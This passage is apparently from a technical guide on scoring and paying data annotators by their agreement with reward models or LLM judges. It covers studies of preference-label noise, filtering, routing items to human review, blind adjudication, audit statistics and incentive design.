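Newer experiments on reward models also suggest that moderate random noise does limited harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models remained competitive with those trained on clean data when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones. Accuracy on the RewardBench test was 80.4% at that noise level and 75.7% when half the labels were replaced. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so replacing half the labels this way adds less error than reversing half of them.

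Accuracy can understate the damage, though. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed random labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap in a small model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one, but accuracy didn't fall in step with the gap. The models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed.

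Wrong labels appear more harmful when the task has checkable answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of errors in the answer keys, with measurable losses when 20% to 30% were wrong. Strict filtering makes more sense for such tasks than for preference data with little spam, where a buyer gains less from it and runs a greater risk of removing legitimate preferences.

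### A gain from removing simulated users

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, tested removing people rather than individual labels. Their method scores ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two responses and click the one they prefer. The responses come from two models, one stronger than the other, and the method assumes that attentive users will choose the stronger model's response more often. The probability that a user chooses it follows the same formula as for gold questions, $\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $\mu$ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model's response and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness. If $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62% of the time, $\eta$ is 0.5. An expectation–maximization algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then ranks them. The result is a crude model-agreement score in which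 the predicted winner is always the stronger model's response.

Cai and Li trained one language model on labels from the 80% of users ranked most attentive and another on everyone's labels. They report that the first model's average reward was over 10% higher and its win rate against the starting model was about 5 percentage points higher. Across the four main tests, the gain in win rate ranged from 1 to 6 points. The percentage increase in reward means little because a Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero, and only differences between rewards matter.

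The test used 400 simulated users, who followed the preferences of a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, when attentive and chose at random otherwise. The same model scored the results. The test therefore shows that removing users who choose at random helps, but it included no users who read carefully and disagreed with the reward model.

As with other agreement scores, such a person can look the same as an inattentive one. Cai and Li acknowledge the underlying problem, noting that a fully attentive user with a $\mu$ of 0.6 produces the same pattern as one with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a $\mu$ of 1. For their main results, they assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for every user.

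The method also works only when the two models differ in quality. When both responses came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with and without the filter.

### Filtering pairs instead of people

A buyer can keep the annotators and filter their labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this with 40 million public preference pairs, most of them containing machine-written text. The process combined human labels, LLM judges and trained reward models:

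1. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked a small set of pairs. They followed guidelines written for each pair and could use search engines and LLMs, but made the final decision themselves.
2. LLM judges labelled more pairs after seeing similar ones that people had labelled. A reward model trained on the LLM labels, and its mistakes on the human-checked pairs determined which pairs the judges labelled next. This ran for eight rounds.
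3. For the tens of millions of remaining pairs, the best reward model checked the recorded label. If it gave the preferred response a probability above 0.5, the pair stayed without further labelling. Otherwise, the LLM judges decided.
4. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, provided a further test. A pair passed if its label agreed with this model and with either the LLM judges or the first reward model.

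The final training set had 26 million pairs. An experimental version added pairs from the discarded pool with their labels reversed, and training on it raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

Most of the improvement came from human labels. In a single-round test, filtering with LLM judges alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over LLM labels alone. In a separate comparison, human labels added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had guidelines, and 3.2 when they had the full set of tools.

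The researchers also ran the eight rounds without human guidance, using only LLM judges and the best reward model. With reversed labels included, the score reached 74.5, compared with 83.0 with human guidance. This comes closest to testing the loop described above, although it concerns pairs rather than annotators. The model that helped filter its own training data didn't collapse, but it improved much less.

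How often people agreed with the filter depended heavily on the choice of reward model. They agreed with the final filter on 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. When Liu and colleagues used two older reward models together, the figures were 71% and 60%. Cai and Li had used one of those two models to simulate users. A buyer who used an older off-the-shelf reward model and blamed the annotator for every mismatch would often be wrong.

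If the better filter's 8% error rate on reversals held for all 14 million discarded pairs, reversing them would make about 1.1 million labels contradict the preference people expressed. The researchers warn that not all discarded pairs are wrong and that their guidelines may miss minority preferences. They also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped pairs an annotator couldn't decide on.

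The table applies several treatments to the original example, with 70 labels for X and 30 for Y.

| Treatment | Labels for X | Labels for Y | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Remove half of the people who prefer Y | 70 | 15 | 1.54 |
| Drop every label that disagrees with the model | 70 | 0 | No limit |
| Reverse every label that disagrees with the model | 100 | 0 | No limit |
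| Drop the whole comparison | 0 | 0 | Set by other comparisons |

"No limit" means that this comparison alone would keep pushing the two rewards apart for as long as training continued. Filtering individual labels by agreement therefore affects contested comparisons more severely than removing some of the annotators does.

Unlike filtering out individual pairs, removing an annotator who disagrees with the model on a fifth of the items also loses the labels they would have given on the other four fifths. The buyer loses that annotator's judgment on new topics too, where nobody yet knows whether the model predicts well. If the buyer has saved the labels a pair filter discarded, they can rerun the filter with a better model, but they can't recover labels that a removed annotator never gave.

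Disagreement with a model can also be a reason to keep a label. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for particular countries by removing the pairs on which people from each country agree with a general reward model. The remaining disagreements make the country's preferences distinctive. The method wouldn't work if the buyer had already removed the annotators who disagreed, and some of the disagreements it keeps may still be spam.

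### Reward models already give split comparisons a clear winner

The Bradley–Terry example assumes that a reward model learns how people divide on each comparison. Real reward models learn this poorly, even when the training data still includes dissenting annotators.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two preference datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that taste or an unclear request influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. For example, people asking whether gold or silver makes a better gift might prefer a 356-word answer or a 53-word one. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

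*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as noisy, but also notes that preference labels are subjective. Some of the flagged labels may well reflect legitimate disagreement, so a buyer who treated the whole 39% as bad work would filter out far too many.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset. One model trained on combined labels from HelpSteer2 gave an average reward gap of 1.57 to pairs on which annotators agreed and 0.86 to pairs that most annotators had called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

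Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the gaps smaller, but the models still didn't distinguish divisive pairs from the rest. In a test of whether a small gap identifies divisive pairs, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where random guessing scores 0.5.

For a Bradley–Terry model, this amounts to testing the certainty score as a way to choose gold questions. An updated version of the Skywork model that simulated Cai and Li's users scored 0.494, so choosing pairs with high certainty does little to keep matters of taste out of a gold set. Selecting only the most certain pairs may be safer than this result suggests, because Zhang and colleagues tested the score over its whole range.

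A reward model that predicts an average score and a spread for each response did better at identifying divisive pairs, though its scores were modest, at 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. It was about as good at picking the preferred response. The model can learn the spread only if the training data includes annotators who disagree. If a buyer removes them first, divisive responses will look much like ones annotators agree on, so a better kind of reward model won't help.

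### Choosing annotators who agree with researchers

Before models were good enough to serve as the reference, developers selected annotators by their agreement with human labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 project that used preference data to train language models to follow instructions. OpenAI's researchers measured how often candidates agreed with their labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%. They also compared candidates' rankings of responses with their own and graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts.

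OpenAI's researchers said that they were "aligning to our preferences". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this the extension model, in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to more items than the designers could label themselves. On this view, an annotator who consistently disagrees with the designers is unsuitable, however carefully they work.

Selecting annotators by agreement with researchers affects the reward gap in the same way as selecting them by agreement with a model. If the researchers prefer X and their cut-off removes half of the people who prefer Y, the gap grows from 0.85 to 1.54. But InstructGPT's researchers set the standard themselves. They wrote the instructions, answered annotators' questions about difficult cases, and published whose preferences they were using. A buyer who replaces the researchers with a reward model may be selecting annotators who like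 long answers, a preference that nobody at the company chose or would defend.

### What a controlled test would compare

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of selecting real annotators by their agreement with a model. Cai and Li removed simulated users, and Liu and colleagues filtered pairs rather than annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues selected real annotators, but by self-consistency, and they didn't test the effect on a reward model.

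A controlled test would start with a pool of annotators who all label the same pairs, including many on which careful people disagree. Some of the annotators should be known spammers. The experimenter would then train reward models on several versions of the data:

- labels from everyone
- labels from the pool after removing the 20% who agree least with a model
- labels from the pool after removing the 20% who do worst on human gold questions
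- labels from the pool after removing a random 20%
- labels from everyone, minus the same number of individual labels that disagree with the model

The random removal is necessary because a smaller dataset can produce a worse reward model no matter which annotators are removed. Every version would need the same base model and several training runs, since differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

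Most importantly, people whom no model has screened should label the test pairs. The experimenter should report separately how well each reward model predicts the labels of annotators whom the score would have removed, and should compare the reward gaps on contested pairs with the actual split of opinion. If selection by model agreement removes mostly spam, predictions should improve for everyone. If it removes dissenters, predictions should get worse for people like them, and the reward gaps on contested pairs should be larger than the split justifies.

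MultiPref would be an easy place to start because each pair already has separate labels from four people. The experimenter would then test the loop by using each new reward model to score a fresh pool and repeating the process.

### How a benchmark can hide the harm

Most buyers judge a reward model by how often it picks the response that people preferred in a set of test pairs. If the same selected annotators label both the training and test data, neither set includes the people whose labels would reveal the problem.

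A reward model that always picks X on comparisons like the one above scores 70% on labels from the original 100 people and 82.4% on labels from the 85 who remain, although the model is the same. If such comparisons make up a fifth of the benchmark and the model gets 95% of the rest right, its overall score rises from 90% to 92.5%. The buyer could easily take this as proof that removing the annotators worked.

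Many datasets also leave out contested items. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their study. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark labelled by a small group of PhD students, removed 15% of samples because the annotators couldn't agree on a preferred response. Removing such samples is reasonable for a benchmark that, like this one, tests clearly stated criteria. But a reward model that has become too decisive about matters of taste would lose no points on the remaining pairs.

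LLM judges can create the same blind spot without any annotators. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used one LLM judge to label both the training and the test pairs for a legal benchmark. If the judge had an odd preference, the reward model could learn it and then score higher on the test because of it. The researchers checked for this by rebuilding the pairs from other judges' labels. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of all pairs and 94.9% of the test pairs. This agreement makes it less likely that one judge's quirk explains the results, but the check wouldn't reveal a preference that all the judges share.

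Franzone and colleagues also tested their models on legal questions from outside the benchmark. Models trained mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria improved by 16.2 percentage points on an American test about housing law. That is better evidence of a real improvement, because the test questions came from elsewhere. The equivalent for reward models trained on selected annotators' labels would be a test labelled by people from outside the pool, including some whose preferences the selection removed.

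## Designing and auditing a scheme that uses model disagreement

A buyer can use a model to find bad labels without driving out careful dissenters. The model's disagreements show which labels are worth checking, people check them, and only the result of the check affects anyone's score. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Sort the tasks into those with a right answer, those that apply a written policy and those that ask for an opinion. Don't score anyone's opinions by agreement with a model.
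2. Compare labels with the model's answers and send disagreements to a reviewer before changing any scores.
3. Hide from the reviewer which label came from the model.
4. Let the reviewer accept both labels or reject both.
5. Score annotators on the reviewer's verdicts, including verdicts on some labels that matched the model's.
6. Pay annotators for disagreeing with the model when the reviewer upholds their label.
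7. Remove someone only when several different kinds of check point to careless work.

The buyer can't do the first step just by reading the instructions, because a task that looks factual may turn out to be a matter of opinion. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items with a kappa of only 0.17. The researchers now want to measure agreement between people before scoring any person or model against the labels, and a buyer could adopt the same rule.

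If annotators often disagree, the instructions may be at fault. Nakamura and colleagues recommend labelling a small random sample by hand and fixing the rules that cause trouble. Several models then label more texts, and people read the ones the models disagree on. These steps are repeated until clearer rules no longer settle the disagreements. Any remaining disagreement among careful annotators is probably legitimate.

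### Deciding which items need a person

Routing means choosing whether a person or a model labels each item. MultiPref, the dataset Jha used, comes from *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a project on learning how to route comparisons. Jha suspects that because routing relies on the labels of individual items, it inherits the differences between experts and crowd workers, but didn't test this.

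The simplest rule is to send people the items on which models disagree. *IFRS Compliance Verification*, a benchmark on company accounts, applied this rule to 20,000 items using three language models. People received the 8,839 items on which the models disagreed, but not the 11,161 on which all three agreed. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an e-commerce system that also predicts whether letting a model reason for longer would help, and sends items to human review only when neither a quick answer nor a reasoned one looks reliable.

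In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a more selective method on preference data. GPT-4o labels every pair, a reward model trains on those labels, and the researchers sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. They keep the best-supported labels, have people relabel some of the worst-supported ones, and train again. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. Without any human labels, repeating the cycle five times brought almost no improvement.

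When the reward model's prediction contradicts a label most strongly, the method reverses the label without showing it to anyone. This did no harm to annotators in the experiment because the labels came from GPT-4o. In a scheme that scores people, this step would be dangerous because it would overrule annotators without review when the model is most confident.

Routing can also use the model's confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had human raters and a model with a search engine check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The model was right on 87.7% of them and the raters' majority verdict on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Giving the raters those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same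 sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

Routing did worse on a broader set of tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including questions about deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. On 12.7% of the items, the majority of three raters was right and Anthropic's Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 set-ups, the routers they tested averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even though they counted only the best-performing rule in each.

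The difference probably depends on how well a model's confidence predicts its mistakes. If a model is confidently wrong, a router that relies on confidence never sends the item to a person. A buyer should therefore use routing for most of the review budget and spend the rest on items drawn at random.

### Hiding the model's answer from reviewers

People who see a model's answer tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, five crowd workers labelled each of 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when the workers hadn't seen its suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they had. Workers failed about 12% of the comprehension checks whether or not they saw suggestions, so these checks wouldn't have revealed the change.

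Jain and colleagues tested which parts of a model's output cause this. On sentences the model got wrong, unassisted raters were right 61.5% of the time, and showing them search results and quoted evidence did not lower their accuracy (64.0%). On sentences the model got right, the same evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When raters also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse on the sentences it got wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with confidence scores lowered overall accuracy. These results favour showing reviewers the model's sources but withholding its conclusion.

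Hiding a model's conclusion among alternatives doesn't seem to be enough to keep it from influencing raters. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, without showing its confidence. On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the raters' majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove the candidates caused the drop.

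Review is safest when the reviewer sees neither the annotator's label nor the model's. Hiding only the model's label is not enough on a yes-or-no question, because a reviewer who sees the annotator's label and knows that the model disagreed can work out the model's answer. The experts in Nahum and colleagues' study saw neither label and reviewed the items in shuffled order. Mixing in some items on which the annotator and the model agreed would stop reviewers from assuming that every item is disputed.

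Atasoy and colleagues didn't blind their adjudication, and they even counted the models' answers as votes. If the two reviewers still disagreed after a discussion, the label was decided by a majority of five votes, one each from the two reviewers, the two models and the original label. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so whenever the two models agreed, their answer won.

Reviewers can still use the model's answer after recording their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what people's sentences reveal about them, showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgment. The model caught some clues that people missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. If the buyer keeps both judgments, it can see how often reviewers change their minds and in which direction.

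Blind review may take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelled emotions in short texts, and hiding the model's labels increased their time by about 50% while agreement fell only slightly. The researchers went back to showing the labels. The crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* were no faster with the model's suggestions, so showing them doesn't always save time.

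Reviewers make mistakes too. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites error rates of 15% to over 40% when one person extracts data from medical studies. In its own audit, reviewers corrected about a third of the data-sharing labels, mostly because people had understood the definition differently. Two reviewers per item are therefore better than one, and they need a way to report unclear instructions.

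### An audit of 200 disagreements

Suppose annotators produce 10,000 labels, the model disagrees with 1,000 of them, and the buyer deducts a point for each disagreement. The buyer then draws 200 of the disagreements at random for blind review. The reviewers find the model right in 120 cases and the annotator right in 50, and accept both labels in the remaining 30.

The annotator gave an acceptable label in 80 of the 200 cases, so 40% of the deductions were unjustified. The standard error is

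$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}}\;\sqrt{\frac{1000-200}{1000-1}} \approx 0.031$$

The second square root corrects for having reviewed a fifth of all the disagreements. The 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 46%, or 340 to 460 unjustified deductions out of 1,000. It would be wider if the disagreements came in clusters of similar items.

Random mistakes by reviewers can have little effect on the estimate. For example, if reviewers wrongly accept 10% of bad labels and wrongly reject 10% of acceptable ones, an observed share of 40% corresponds to a true share of 37.5%. A bias that the reviewers share with the model would do more damage, because they would uphold the model's mistakes.

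Real audits have produced a wide range of results:

- *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* had an expert examine 85 disagreements between human reviewers and GPT-5-mini. The expert sided with the human in 47%, sided with the model in 31% and chose something in between in 22%. This review wasn't blind, since the expert read both sides' reasons.
- *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that the annotators had made the mistake in 28.6% of o3-mini's apparent errors and 41.9% of GPT-4o's. In a few other cases, both were wrong.
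- In Shi and colleagues' data, the human majority was right on 45% of the items that either it or Sonnet, but not both, got right. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that models find hard.

Any of these rates would make automatic deductions hard to defend, but they differ too much for a buyer to borrow one.

The overall 40% can also hide large differences between groups. The same 200 reviews might break down like this, with approximate 95% intervals:

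| Group | Reviewed | Unjustified deductions | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 40 | 26 | 65% | 50–78% |
| Generalists | 160 | 54 | 34% | 27–41% |
| English | 150 | 51 | 34% | 27–42% |
| German | 50 | 29 | 58% | 44–71% |
| Factual questions | 110 | 26 | 24% | 17–32% |
| Questions of style | 90 | 54 | 60% | 50–70% |

On these numbers, the buyer should stop deducting points on questions of style, where most of the deductions were unjustified. The cause of the difference between languages is less clear. The model may be worse at German, or the German annotators may have received more questions of style. Comparing the languages within each task type would help, but some of those groups would contain only about a dozen reviews. The buyer could review extra disagreements from the small groups, as long as it gives each review from those groups less weight when calculating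 the overall rate.

The buyer also shouldn't respond to the audit by returning 40% of everybody's lost points. A specialist who lost 20 points probably deserves more of them back than a generalist who lost 20, and only a review of each person's labels can show how many.

### Checking agreements as well

A review of disagreements never finds the mistakes that an annotator and the model share. Suppose the buyer also reviews 200 of the 9,000 agreements and finds that both were wrong on 6, or 3%. At that rate, the agreements would contain about 270 shared errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 580. The disagreements contain about 600 more annotator errors, so an audit of disagreements alone would miss nearly a third of the annotators' mistakes.

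If the reviewers found no errors in a sample of 200 agreements, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 135 labels.

Medical researchers know this problem from evaluating diagnostic tests. In discrepancy analysis, they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only when the first two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also names it as a source of bias. When the third test settles a disagreement in favour of the new test, the new test's measured accuracy rises, and nothing can lower it because nobody rechecks the agreements.

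*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* acknowledges that it didn't check the items where model and human labels agreed, but speculates that shared errors are very rare because those items are easier. That may be true of random slips, but it is a poor assumption when annotators copy a chatbot or their pay depends on matching the model.

### Scoring and paying on reviewed outcomes

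Reviewers will usually check a larger share of an annotator's disagreements than of their agreements, and the score has to correct for this. Take someone with 1,000 labels, of which 860 match the model and 140 don't. Reviewers check 40 from each group and accept 39 of the matching labels and 16 of the others. The raw result, 55 out of 80, is only 69%. Weighting each group by its size gives

$$0.86 \times \frac{39}{40} + 0.14 \times \frac{16}{40} \approx 0.89$$

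This figure estimates how often the annotator's labels are acceptable, which is what the buyer wanted to know. The estimate is rough because one more rejected label among the 40 agreements would lower it by about two percentage points.

Even if a scheme cancels unjustified deductions, annotators can still earn more by matching the model than by dissenting honestly. The annotator described earlier is 70% sure of A but sees an 80% chance that the model will choose B. Suppose a match earns $1 automatically, a disputed label earns $1 if a reviewer upholds it, and A is always right when the model chooses A. Answering B then earns $0.80 on average, while answering A earns $0.70, made up of $0.20 from matches and $0.50 from upheld disputes.

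If an upheld dispute earns $1.50 instead, answering A is worth $0.95. The higher payment doesn't reward contradicting the model for its own sake. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who always chooses the opposite answer earns an average of $0.15 per item, compared with $1 for matching.

A cleaner solution is to choose items for paid review at random and pay a flat rate for the rest. On a reviewed item, the annotator then has a 70% chance of the bonus for answering A and a 30% chance for answering B, whatever the model chose. Random selection requires more reviews to find the same number of mistakes, so a buyer might use random reviews to set pay and disagreements to decide which labels to correct.

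An annotator should be removed only after failing several checks that err for different reasons, such as blind review, human-written gold questions, consistency on repeated items and a test for implausibly fast work. If one check wrongly flags 8% of careful annotators and an independent one wrongly flags 5%, only 0.4% of them will fail both. Two scores based on language models don't provide this protection, because the same mistake by the models can lower both. Someone should then read the annotator's labels before deciding, as European rules on platform work require.

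### Signs that a scheme rewards conformity

The clearest warning sign is agreement with the model rising while accuracy on independently reviewed items stays flat or falls. Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and over six months annotators' agreement with it rises from 86% to 92% while their accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. By the earlier formula for agreement, the share of items that both get wrong has grown from 0.5% to 4%, so the annotators now repeat 40% of the model's mistakes, up from 5%.

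Overall accuracy can improve while this happens. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% when a Gemini model split tasks into parts and suggested answers, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong when working alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A buyer should therefore keep a hidden set of items that the model is known to get wrong and track annotators' accuracy on it separately.

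Falling variety in the labels is another sign. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, full agreement among the five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the page highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. With suggestions shown as text, the number of quotes labelled as "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, which would change what an analyst concluded about why people got vaccinated. Variety can also fall for a good reason, such as clearer instructions. A drop is more worrying if it followed a new bonus or threshold while the instructions stayed the same.

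The buyer should also check for experts who score below novices, since the models Jha tested agreed more with crowd workers than with experts. The experts may have received harder items, so the buyer should compare both groups on the same items. If the experts still score lower, a blind review of the items where they disagreed with the model will show whether the experts or the model made the mistakes.

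Finally, the buyer can replace the reference model and see whether the ranking of annotators changes. Some change is normal because every score depends partly on chance. To measure how much, the buyer can split the items in half and use the same model to rank the annotators on each half. If switching models on the same items changes the ranking more than switching halves does, the ranking depends heavily on the choice of model.

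An unchanged ranking is much weaker evidence that the scheme is sound, because the scheme may penalize the same dissenting annotators with either model. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, with a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the kappa for the two human annotators. Shi and colleagues also found that Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's.

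### What the procedure costs and when to skip it

Human time accounts for nearly all of the cost. Nahum and colleagues estimate that model labels are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human ones. An audit of 200 disagreements and 200 agreements takes 40 hours if two reviewers each spend three minutes per item. At $50 an hour, that is $2,000, or 20 cents for each of the 10,000 labels. Reviewing all 1,000 disagreements would take 100 hours and cost $5,000.

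This is worth doing when labels are expensive, as they are in most preference data, or when the score affects someone's income. It would be excessive for a shop that pays a few cents per label to sort photos of shoes and bags. If the model is almost always right on those photos, plain agreement is accurate enough, and a few gold questions with a low threshold would catch anyone clicking at random.

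The simple scheme is also reasonable when the score only decides whose work gets a second look, because a mistake then doesn't harm the annotator. The buyer should run the audit before using the same score to set pay or close accounts.
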